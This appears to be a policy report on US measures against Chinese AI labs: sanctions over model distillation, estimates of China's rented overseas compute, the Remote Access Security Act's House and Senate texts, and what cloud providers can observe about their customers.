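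A listing can also damage a lab's reputation with investors and foreign customers, though it does not forbid them from dealing with the lab. The table compares listing with two measures that could apply more directly to API access.

| Measure | Can Americans send the lab chips or unpublished software? | Can a developer answer its API queries? | Can Americans use models it has published? |
|---|---|---|---|
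| Entity List | Only with a license, which BIS usually refuses | Yes, under BIS's traditional view | Yes |
| Is-informed letter telling a developer not to serve the lab | The letter would not change this | Only with a license, if access counts as an export | Yes |
| Treasury blocking sanctions | No, without Treasury permission | No, unless the exemption for informational materials applies | Uncertain |

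The Entity List would cover API queries only if Congress or BIS treated API access as requiring a license. BIS took that position in its June letter to Anthropic, but its authority to do so is doubtful. Congress could settle the question by passing a statute that covers access to models. Treasury sanctions would avoid the question because they can also cover services.

None of these measures would make it easier to identify the lab. Anthropic already refuses to serve Moonshot, and the alleged distillers gained access under other names. A legal ban would mainly change the risks for American companies. The Treasury can fine a company that unknowingly serves a sanctioned customer, so developers and cloud companies would have a strong reason to check who is behind an account. Just Security acknowledges that this would burden them, and that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American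 firms whose products use Chinese open models.

### Proof and attribution

Sanctions require the government to connect accounts to a particular lab, and distillers work hard to hide that connection. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports concerns that H.R. 8283 requires too little evidence before the government names a company on the public list, and that it could lead officials to rely on AI developers' claims. One proposed remedy is a public summary of the evidence for every accusation.

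Just Security sees the required assessment as an improvement because the debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied. The assessment could also show how much distillation contributed to each lab's models, which those disclosures do not establish. However, the original bill bars the State Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission. The payment records and account data that identify a lab might therefore stay secret, which would make it hard for the accused company to rebut them.

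Officials could infer an attack from circumstances that also fit some innocent customers. For example, a software company building its own small model might send Claude millions of programming questions from hundreds of employee accounts. To tell it apart from a distiller, officials would need to know what the company did with the answers, and the best evidence of that is on its own computers.

### Ordinary research

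Much ordinary research also relies on distillation. 何 reports the objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and can change often. Critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

The bill's original definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack, wherever that person lives. Supporters can answer that the bill is aimed at foreign companies and expressly protects authorized training. But a university group in Munich that trained a small model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could technically meet the definition, even if it paid full price under its own name. The State Department would probably ignore such a group, but the group's lawyers might still tell it to drop the project.

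Fedasiuk also wants the government to punish large-scale fraud but keep distillation itself legal. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Limiting the law to fraud would protect the Munich group, but a lab that bought its data from honest customers might also escape punishment.

### Chinese retaliation

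Tom's Hardware reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the distillation allegations as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. China has shown it can impose costly ones. In October 2025, less than two weeks after BIS extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need. In November, the two governments suspended both measures for a year.

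Just Security argues that optional sanctions help because the president can hold them back while he negotiates. If the labs can prove they have stopped copying, he need not impose them. But the same discretion lets him put off sanctions indefinitely for the sake of other business with Beijing, as the administration did with the June listings. A lab that expects such a delay has little reason to give up useful training data.

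### Antitrust law

Developers that share information about distillers are also competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that the companies were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what the law allowed.

Just Security argues that antitrust law would probably allow companies to exchange a narrow set of technical warning signs, but expects cautious company lawyers to limit the exchange anyway. It proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a joint statement like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Congress could then write protection for these exchanges into law, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. The White House memorandum cannot provide that protection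 because a memorandum does not change antitrust law.

An exemption would need limits, because developers could use talks about suspicious customers to discuss prices or agree on whom to serve. A shared blacklist could also cut an innocent company off from every leading American model at once. Developers would reduce both risks by sharing technical signs of fraud and deciding individually whether to close an account.

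## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent outside China?

A lab that trains its model on another model's answers still needs chips, and Chinese companies get many of their best chips by renting them abroad. Estimates published in 2026 suggest they rent computing power equivalent to roughly 600,000 to 1.8 million H100s. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. BIS gave no figure either when it restricted these rentals in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

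### How the arrangement works

In a typical deal, a company in a country such as Malaysia buys Nvidia chips and installs them in a data center. A Chinese company rents the chips and sends its code and training data over the internet. Many of these contracts run for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Before the November rule, these deals were generally lawful, even though the operator could not have shipped the same chips to China without a license. A data center executive in Singapore called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware and to stay within the rules, TechSpot reports.

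When training is finished, the customer downloads the model's weights. The customer can then run the model in China, run it on chips rented elsewhere, or publish it for anyone to use. If the United States later cuts off access to the chips used for training, the customer still has the model.

This division of work suits Chinese chips, which are better established for running finished models than for training new ones. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* guesses that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often to serve users, but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and usually the largest stage of training.

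### INF Tech in Indonesia

The best-documented case is small. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, so Indosat bought 2,304. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, uses the chips to develop AI for finance and health care.

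Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* says an Indonesian company operates the chips in Jakarta. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says they ended up in China, but the Jakarta account fits the rest of the story much better. Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal, which they would hardly have done if the chips had been shipped to China without a license.

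Indosat bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, which particularly worried American politicians, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The timing may also matter legally. If INF Tech used more than half of the Jakarta site's computing power, the deal might have broken the October 2023 rule as BIS now reads it, though few people read it that way at the time.

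The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

ByteDance rents much more. In 2024 The Information reported that it was using Nvidia chips in the United States that belonged to the American cloud company Oracle. ByteDance then became a major Oracle customer in Malaysia. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credit this relationship with turning the state of Johor into the world's second-largest AI hub.

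ByteDance also plans to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. Aolani buys the chips from Aivres, installs them in Malaysia and makes them available to ByteDance for research and development. Nvidia said the deal complied with export controls, and BIS apparently had no objection, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

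Less is known about Alibaba's rentals. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, such training had increased steadily since April, when the United States tightened limits on sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China. Non-Chinese companies could lawfully buy the chips used for this training and sell access to them.

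Tencent has signed at least three large deals to rent chips outside China. In December 2025 it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, the Carnegie Endowment says. It has arranged to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The third deal gives it 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia through the British company Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The summary puts Nscale's leases with Chinese customers at about $3 billion.

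The table converts these deals to H100-equivalents by counting every chip as about 2.5 H100s, which is Epoch AI's figure for the B200. Some of the chips in the Oracle deal may be less powerful.

| Chinese customer | Who supplies the chips | Chips reported | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, in Indonesia | 2,304 | 6,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, in Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 |
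| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 38,000 |
| Tencent | Oracle, in Southeast Asia | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia | 6,000 | 15,000 |

These five deals come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and more than 60 percent of that is Tencent's contract with Oracle. The total excludes everything ByteDance rents from Oracle and everything Alibaba rents. Even INF Tech's cluster is nearly eight times the size at which the November rule requires a license.

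### Renting inside the United States

The 2024 reports about Oracle concerned chips in the United States. According to TweakTown's *Loophole*, the state-owned phone company China Telecom was reportedly making similar arrangements with other cloud companies. Chinese customers have used restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services since at least 2023, according to ServerNews.

These rentals don't depend on an export of chips, so the November rule affects them much less. Their size is also unknown. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

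### The estimate of 670,000

The most widely used estimate comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), published in the newsletter The Substrate. King calculated how much computing power Chinese companies could rent and how much they reportedly do rent.

For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the main American chip suppliers sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million, and removing the chips that American frontier labs use left about 11 million. After looking more closely at the smaller buyers, King concluded that about 9 million were available for anyone to rent.

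China could be renting 9 million H100-equivalents only if no bank, university or software company anywhere else rented any. The number is therefore an upper limit, and is of little use for estimating how much China actually rents.

The lower bound of 670,000 is based on press investigations of what Chinese companies rent. King thinks the real amount is probably close to this figure if the reports are accurate, but stresses that it "is not known". The upper bound is more than 13 times the lower one.

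Even the lower bound could be too high, because press reports include chips that nobody has installed yet. The reports also omit secret deals, which lowers the total.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, used King's lower figure to argue for the Remote Access Security Act. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says that rented chips could increase China's computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. If 670,000 is 60 percent of what China has otherwise, then China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents:

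670,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1,117,000

The claim that renting adds "at least 60 percent" to China's computing power is plausible, but it probably leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) says that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents known to have been diverted equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which puts legal purchases and domestic production at about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggled chips brings the total to about 2 million, and 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would add about a third to that. The "at least 60 percent" figure is therefore true only relative to computing power that China bought legally or made itself.

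### Other estimates

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total, to show how much the total varies. The inputs included clusters in Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States, and a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

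The largest source of uncertainty in the estimate was ByteDance's use of Oracle's chips in Johor. The chip count for INF Tech's cluster is confirmed, but the cluster makes up less than 1 percent of the total, so the count hardly narrows the range. A credible figure from Oracle would narrow it much more.

The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, expects remote access to account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A quarter of the total equals a third of the rest, so the 2026 figure to compare with the 60 percent from IAPS is 33 percent.

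| Estimate | Rented power (H100-equivalents) | Everything else China has | Rented share of the total | Increase from renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and IAPS | 670,000 | About 1.1 million (implied) | 38% | 60% |
| ChinaTalk | 1,026,000 | About 1.8 million | 36% | 56% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | | | 25% | 33% |

King and ChinaTalk agree on the share mainly because ChinaTalk assumes both more renting and a larger supply of chips in China, in which it includes smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress's lower share doesn't necessarily mean it expects less renting, since China's own supply of chips may have grown by the end of the year.

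ChinaTalk checked its total with a second method. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates how many chips Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. Two authors worked separately on the two estimates, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips. The match is encouraging, but part of it could be luck. The demand-side estimate assumes, for instance, that Chinese businesses use AI through APIs about 40 percent as much as American ones, and companies disclose little that could confirm this. The second method also can't show how many of the chips are rented.

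Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts the chips that Chinese companies own and excludes those they rent abroad. Its totals for China are sometimes compared with these figures, but the two measure different things.

OpenAI alone uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. By these estimates, all Chinese companies together rent less computing power than OpenAI uses. They also divide it among themselves, so no Chinese lab is likely to come close to OpenAI's total by renting.

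### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as King's figure for rented ones. The similarity is a coincidence, because smuggled chips enter China in violation of export controls and rented chips stay abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips is lower, at about 452,000, but falls within Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

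It is sometimes hard to tell whether a chip has been smuggled into China or is being rented to a Chinese company from abroad, because Malaysia is a center for both. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If an operator in Malaysia reports renting its chips to a Chinese customer but has secretly shipped some of them to China, an analyst might count those chips twice.

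The authorities also suspect the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Business records show that an Alibaba subsidiary lent money to a Malaysian data center company linked to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The loan shows a business connection, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

### Planned chips and running chips

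A signed contract can cover much more hardware than is running. In March 2026 Aolani said it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, while the chips planned for ByteDance were worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). If the operating hardware was the same kind as the planned chips, about 4 percent of the planned cluster was running.

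That greatly affects what ByteDance could train. Suppose it wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in BIS's since-deleted control on model weights. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations per second, and in practice a training run might achieve 30 percent of that. The full 90,000 H100-equivalents would finish in about three weeks, while the 4 percent that was running in March would need almost a year and a half.

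Satellite images can help show which data centers are finished. Epoch AI used them, along with company disclosures and other evidence, to estimate that one Johor campus runs 584,000 H100-equivalents and cost $17.9 billion. If Chinese companies rented all of it, this campus would account for 87 percent of King's lower bound. But the images don't show who uses the chips, so whether the right national total is 600,000 or well over a million may depend on who the customers are at a few large sites.

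### Training models and serving users

Chips rented abroad are probably useful for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and other countries. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with other chips in the same data center. The customer in China only needs to send its data beforehand and check on progress, so a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly already train their models on rented chips abroad.

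Delay matters more when users are waiting for an answer, but it seldom rules out serving them from abroad. One reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data overseas are a larger obstacle. Rented chips could also serve a Chinese company's foreign customers. Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe for this kind of work, after the White House said the company had used such chips in Thailand.

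The estimates don't separate these uses, so they can't be used to tell how much rented computing power goes into new models. The H100-equivalent is also a better measure for some uses than for others, because it counts how many calculations a chip can do and ignores its memory. The H20, which Chinese companies bought in large numbers until 2025, counts as about 0.15 of an H100 but is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. A comparison in H100-equivalents therefore understates how useful the chips in China are for serving users.

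ByteDance also runs recommendation systems for its video apps. The November rule exempts systems that only make recommendations, so some of the chips ByteDance rents might not need a license.

### The first weeks of the new rule

All these estimates of current use either predate the November rule or describe a trend that the rule may break. Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals. It reportedly told its cloud partners verbally that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, though only in new contracts. Nvidia has not publicly confirmed or denied this.

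Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting those chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba, which had planned to spend more overseas than Tencent, is also moving part of its budget, and so is ByteDance. None of them has settled on an amount, because they don't yet know how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. Chinese chipmakers also can't produce enough to meet demand.

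The smaller labs report more immediate trouble. AsiaOne says Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that losing overseas chips could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. These reports suggest both labs depend heavily on rented chips. But data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so the rule had not yet forced them to stop. Any delay in November more likely came from new contracts that fell through, Nvidia's own limits, or operators that stopped early.

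## What would the Remote Access Security Act change?

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let BIS require a license before a foreign customer uses American chips or software over a network. BIS would first have to write rules on which items, customers and uses need a license, so the bill would not ban any rental by itself. The House passed the bill in January 2026. The Senate had not voted on it by early December, when this Congress had about a month left.

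BIS already restricted large rentals in November, so RASA would change less than its sponsors expected. It would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and let BIS regulate Chinese companies' use of chips inside the United States. The House version might also let BIS control API access to AI models.

### What BIS could do with the new power

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the U.S. House passed it, would add remote access to the activities the president can control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would also amend ECRA's licensing and penalty sections to match. If BIS then required a license for a type of rental, it could fine a data center that provided that rental without one. It could also bar violators from using controlled items remotely, as it can now bar them from exporting those items.

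Before issuing any rules, Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees what the security risk is, how the rules would address it and how they would likely affect the American economy. It would not need the committees' approval.

The bill sets no deadline and does not require a rule. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS could regulate remote access to a wide range of technologies, or only to certain items, customers or uses. Supporters sometimes describe the bill as if it were already a ban. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) claims that because of the bill, foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled American technology. In the House debate, Democrat Gabe Amo said it "demands that the administration act", according to the Congressional Record (2026).

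Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Senate version in December 2025. He said BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). BIS has since required a license for large rentals, and a data center that challenged that rule in court could quote McCormick. If Congress passed RASA, BIS could reissue the rule under the new power and avoid much of the dispute over its authority.

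Unlike the November rule, both versions of RASA would also cover a Shanghai company that rents chips in Virginia, because they apply wherever the chips are.

### From the 2024 bill to the defense package

The House first passed the bill in September 2024, in a package of legislation on China, according to Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024). The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Nobody spoke against it in the floor debate.

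McCormick's version, S. 3519, has two Democratic sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, and another Republican, Tom Cotton. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and appears to still be there.

In June 2026 Lawler tried another way to pass the whole House text, proposing to add it to the annual defense authorization bill (Lawler 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The House passed its defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, but the Senate had failed a week earlier to start debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a final package.

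In early December they cleared three technology bills for that package: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. RASA was not among them, but Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act contains provisions, backed by McCormick, to keep Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. The leaders had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear how closely these provisions followed RASA. If Eastland's description is complete, the provisions would not cover chips rented inside the United States or API access to models.

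The rest of the AI Overwatch Act deals with sales. It would block exports of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, got the act into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

If the Senate does not act on RASA by January 3, 2027, both versions lapse, and the House would have to vote again in the new Congress. Democratic control of both chambers should not hurt a bill with Democratic sponsors and a large majority in the last House vote. The defense package could be a bigger obstacle, because if it becomes law with McCormick's provisions, many members may think they have already dealt with remote access.

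### How the House and Senate texts differ

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
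| Services | Any network connection, including the internet | IaaS only |
| Knowledge | Access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" | No such test attached to the access |
| Risk | Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | Commerce determines that the remote access is a national security risk; the bill gives three examples |
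| Duration | Permanent | Ten years |

The Senate bill's examples are training AI models that could enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks or systems that evade human oversight; using tools designed for offensive hacking; and conducting surveillance that undermines human rights. The source for the ten-year limit is PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes bills.

The limit to listed items matters because it excludes EAR99 items, the category for nearly every American product without a listing. The 2024 bill, as Congress published it, also covered only items on the Commerce Control List, though it applied to any foreign person. The House has since widened the bill, while the Senate bill keeps the old limit on items and adds new limits on users and services.

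Both versions leave gaps in which users they cover. The House text covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which is a foreign person, but generally not one incorporated in Delaware, because export law treats companies incorporated in the United States as American. The Senate text covers companies that are located or headquartered in the named countries or subject to their jurisdiction. It is debatable whether that includes the Singapore subsidiary. BIS avoided this problem in its November rule by looking at where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered.

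The Senate text also names fewer countries than the November rule, which covers Belarus and Cuba, among others, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If Congress passed the Senate version, a data center with a large Belarusian customer could argue that lawmakers had chosen which countries to cover. BIS could reply that its November rule regulates how people use exported chips and does not need the new power.

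In the House's knowledge test, "negligent" grammatically describes the foreign user's access, which leaves it unclear whether a cloud company's own carelessness counts. Freshfields reads the test as requiring at least negligence about whether someone is using the item remotely. If a data center rented 2,000 chips to a new Singapore company whose bills were all paid from Shenzhen, a careful operator would ask who owned the company. An operator that didn't ask might be liable even if it never suspected anything.

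The test could also protect careful companies from civil penalties, which BIS can impose for many unlicensed exports without proving fault. Under the House text, an operator that made reasonable checks but was deceived could argue that the access did not meet the definition. Criminal liability would not change, because the text expressly preserves the standard of proof about the defendant's state of mind.

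### Three ways a Shanghai firm might use American technology

Suppose a Shanghai firm rents bare machines with H100s in a Malaysian data center, installs its own software and trains an AI model itself. Both texts cover this because the chips are on the Commerce Control List, the user is a Chinese company and the service is IaaS. Commerce would still have to make its finding about risk and issue a rule before the firm or the data center needed a license.

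Next, suppose the firm uses a managed platform. The firm uploads its data and chooses some settings, and the provider's software assigns the work to machines and runs the training. The firm ends up with the same model, trained on the same kind of chips. The House text covers this because the firm is still using the chips over a network. The Senate text probably does not, because the service is platform as a service (PaaS).

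In the third case, the firm trains nothing and sends questions to a finished American model through its API. IAPS and Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* both read the House text as covering SaaS, so it probably covers API access. The firm is using both the model, which is subject to the EAR if it counts as software or technology, and the chips that run it, which are undisputedly items. Commerce could therefore rely on the chips even if a court decided that a model was not an item.

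If Commerce found a serious risk, the House text would therefore let it issue something close to its June 2026 order to Anthropic without claiming that API access is an export. It could restrict every foreign user again, since the text is not limited to particular countries. But the argument that using a model means remotely using the chip it runs on would also apply to ordinary online services, such as a translator that runs on an H100 and is used by someone in Paris.

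The Senate text probably does not cover API customers, because API access to a model is not IaaS. BIS could add AI models to the Commerce Control List, but API access would still not be IaaS. Some arrangements would be harder to classify, such as a contract that gives a customer dedicated machines with the provider's model already installed.

### Adding managed platforms

IAPS, the think tank that supports RASA, wants the Senate to cover PaaS as well as IaaS while keeping the bill limited to listed items. Otherwise a Chinese company could escape a license requirement by moving its training from rented machines to a managed service, perhaps with the same provider. The government standard that defines these terms sorts services by how much of the system the customer manages. That division has little to do with how much computing power the customer gets, which is what matters for training a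 powerful model.

IAPS's proposed wording would expressly cover services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. This would close the gap, but "operate" may be too broad. A person who sends questions to a finished model is arguably operating it, and the chips it runs on are already listed, so BIS might claim power over API access under this version too. IAPS probably did not intend this, because it treats access to finished models as a separate question about SaaS. The Senate could avoid the ambiguity by covering only the operation of models that the customer has trained or supplied.

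Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Some developers let customers train a closed model further through an API without giving them the weights. IAPS's wording would cover that service, although the law might still not cover ordinary questions to the same model.

IAPS does not oppose giving BIS power over access to models, but argues that if Congress does so, it should clearly define what BIS can and cannot control. BIS would then have less reason to stretch rules that were not written for AI models.

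### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The most serious objection to the House text is that it is too broad. It could let BIS regulate almost any American program that foreigners use online, from accounting software to video calls. IAPS warns that a bill this broad could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services".

The sponsors reply that they are concerned with chips used for AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the bill makes clear that export law covers cloud computing "just like physical chips", as quoted by Latham & Watkins. Commerce must find a serious risk before it acts, as supporters can point out, but it need only find that use of the item "could" pose one, and a company would struggle to challenge that finding in court. The text, not the sponsors' intent, would bind a future commerce secretary.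 If chips are the sponsors' real concern, they would lose little by restoring the 2024 bill's limit to listed items.

The House text also raises a civil-liberties problem. It covers foreigners living in the United States, so a company enforcing a broad restriction might need to check the nationality of every user, including Americans. A foreign journalist or student could lose access to ordinary research tools because of a risk that other people pose.

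The Senate bill applies only to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, a limit that would answer much of the objection. The House bill has no such limit. Representative Michael Baumgartner described it on the House floor as if it did, shortly before the House passed it, but a court would go by the text.

Trade lawyers also expect compliance to be expensive. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which have assumed for nearly twenty years that providing computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advises companies to screen customers, review their contracts and plan for losing cloud access while a license application is pending. Compliance would be harder for a small provider than for Amazon or Microsoft.

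Amo and Lawler replied in the debate that Congress wrote the old rules before remote access became a serious threat and must update them. For chip rentals, the November rule has already imposed much of the burden. Chip suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data center's customers include companies from restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). RASA would add relatively little to this unless BIS used it to regulate smaller rentals or other products. Companies that sell software online have more reason to worry about RASA, because the November rule mostly doesn't apply to them.

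Another concern is that foreign customers will turn away from American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. He was arguing against the three bills in the defense package, but foreign companies could also turn away from American cloud services if they feared losing access to them.

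He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This is weak evidence about allies, because Chinese buyers already faced American restrictions. Still, a bank in Frankfurt would have more reason to look for a European or Chinese supplier under the House text than under the Senate text, because only the House text could apply to the bank itself. Wyden replies that keeping advanced chips from China and Russia is essential to America's AI leadership and competitiveness.

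Foreign governments may also object to American control over data centers run by their own companies. Under the act, a Malaysian operator could break American law by serving a Chinese customer whom Malaysian law allows it to serve. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring cases against foreign companies as well as American ones. The sponsors intend the act to cover overseas data centers, and McCormick's office uses a Chinese firm renting chips in one as its main example. They think that if the United States can forbid exporting a chip to a customer, it should be able to control that customer's remote use of the same chip.

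That is a consistent position, and BIS already claims power over American-origin chips anywhere in the world. But BIS cannot send inspectors into a Malaysian data center without permission. Its practical threat is to stop the operator from buying more American chips.

### Theft and chips that American law doesn't cover

RASA would do little about stolen weights. The House text, read literally, would cover a hacker in Shanghai who breaks into a server in Virginia, because he is a foreign person purposefully accessing an item over a network. But that would at most add another charge against him, and once he had copied the weights to his own machines, he would no longer be using them remotely.

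The bill also would not cover chips outside American jurisdiction. If a chip was designed and made in China without American technology, a data center in Malaysia could rent it to anyone. This gap is small for now, since Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand at home, but it would grow if they began to export large numbers of competitive chips. American chips smuggled into China remain subject to the EAR, but a company that uses them in its own building is not using them remotely, so RASA would give BIS no new power over the company.

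Neither text explains how a cloud company should identify its customers. If a Shanghai firm rents chips through a front company in Singapore, the cloud company might not know that it needs a license, even if BIS has the authority to require one.

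## Could cloud providers tell who is using their chips, and for what?

A cloud provider can usually spot a very large training run without reading the customer's data. It has more trouble finding out who is behind the customer, and it learns little about the purpose of a small job. This matters because the November 2026 rule depends on which companies use a data center's chips, and a rule under RASA probably would too.

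### What a provider can see

To send a bill, a provider has to know the customer's name, who is paying, how many chips the customer is renting and for how long. It can also see where the customer logs in from and how much data goes in and out. Encryption hides the contents but not the amount or the destination. If a customer sends a terabyte of data to an address in Shanghai on the last day of its rental, the provider can guess that the data contains a model's weights.

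Electricity use can also help distinguish training a model from serving it to users. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. Occasionally many of them go idle, and the whole facility's power drops toward 20 to 25 percent within seconds before recovering. When a data center serves a finished model, its power use varies much less regularly because it depends on when people send requests.

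A provider could learn more by looking inside the machines a customer rents. But privacy and confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts forbid this, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out. Hospitals and banks would be unlikely to rent machines without them.

### What it can't easily see

The customer named on a contract may be a shell company. A Shanghai firm could register a company in Singapore with a local director and bank account, and every document the provider asks for would be genuine. To find the real owner, the provider would have to trace the shares through other companies, perhaps in countries that don't publish company ownership.

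Resale hides the chips' users from the cloud provider, even when nobody lies. A provider that leases 5,000 chips to another cloud company sees one customer, though 50 firms may be using them. Resellers generally don't track their customers' identities, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024).

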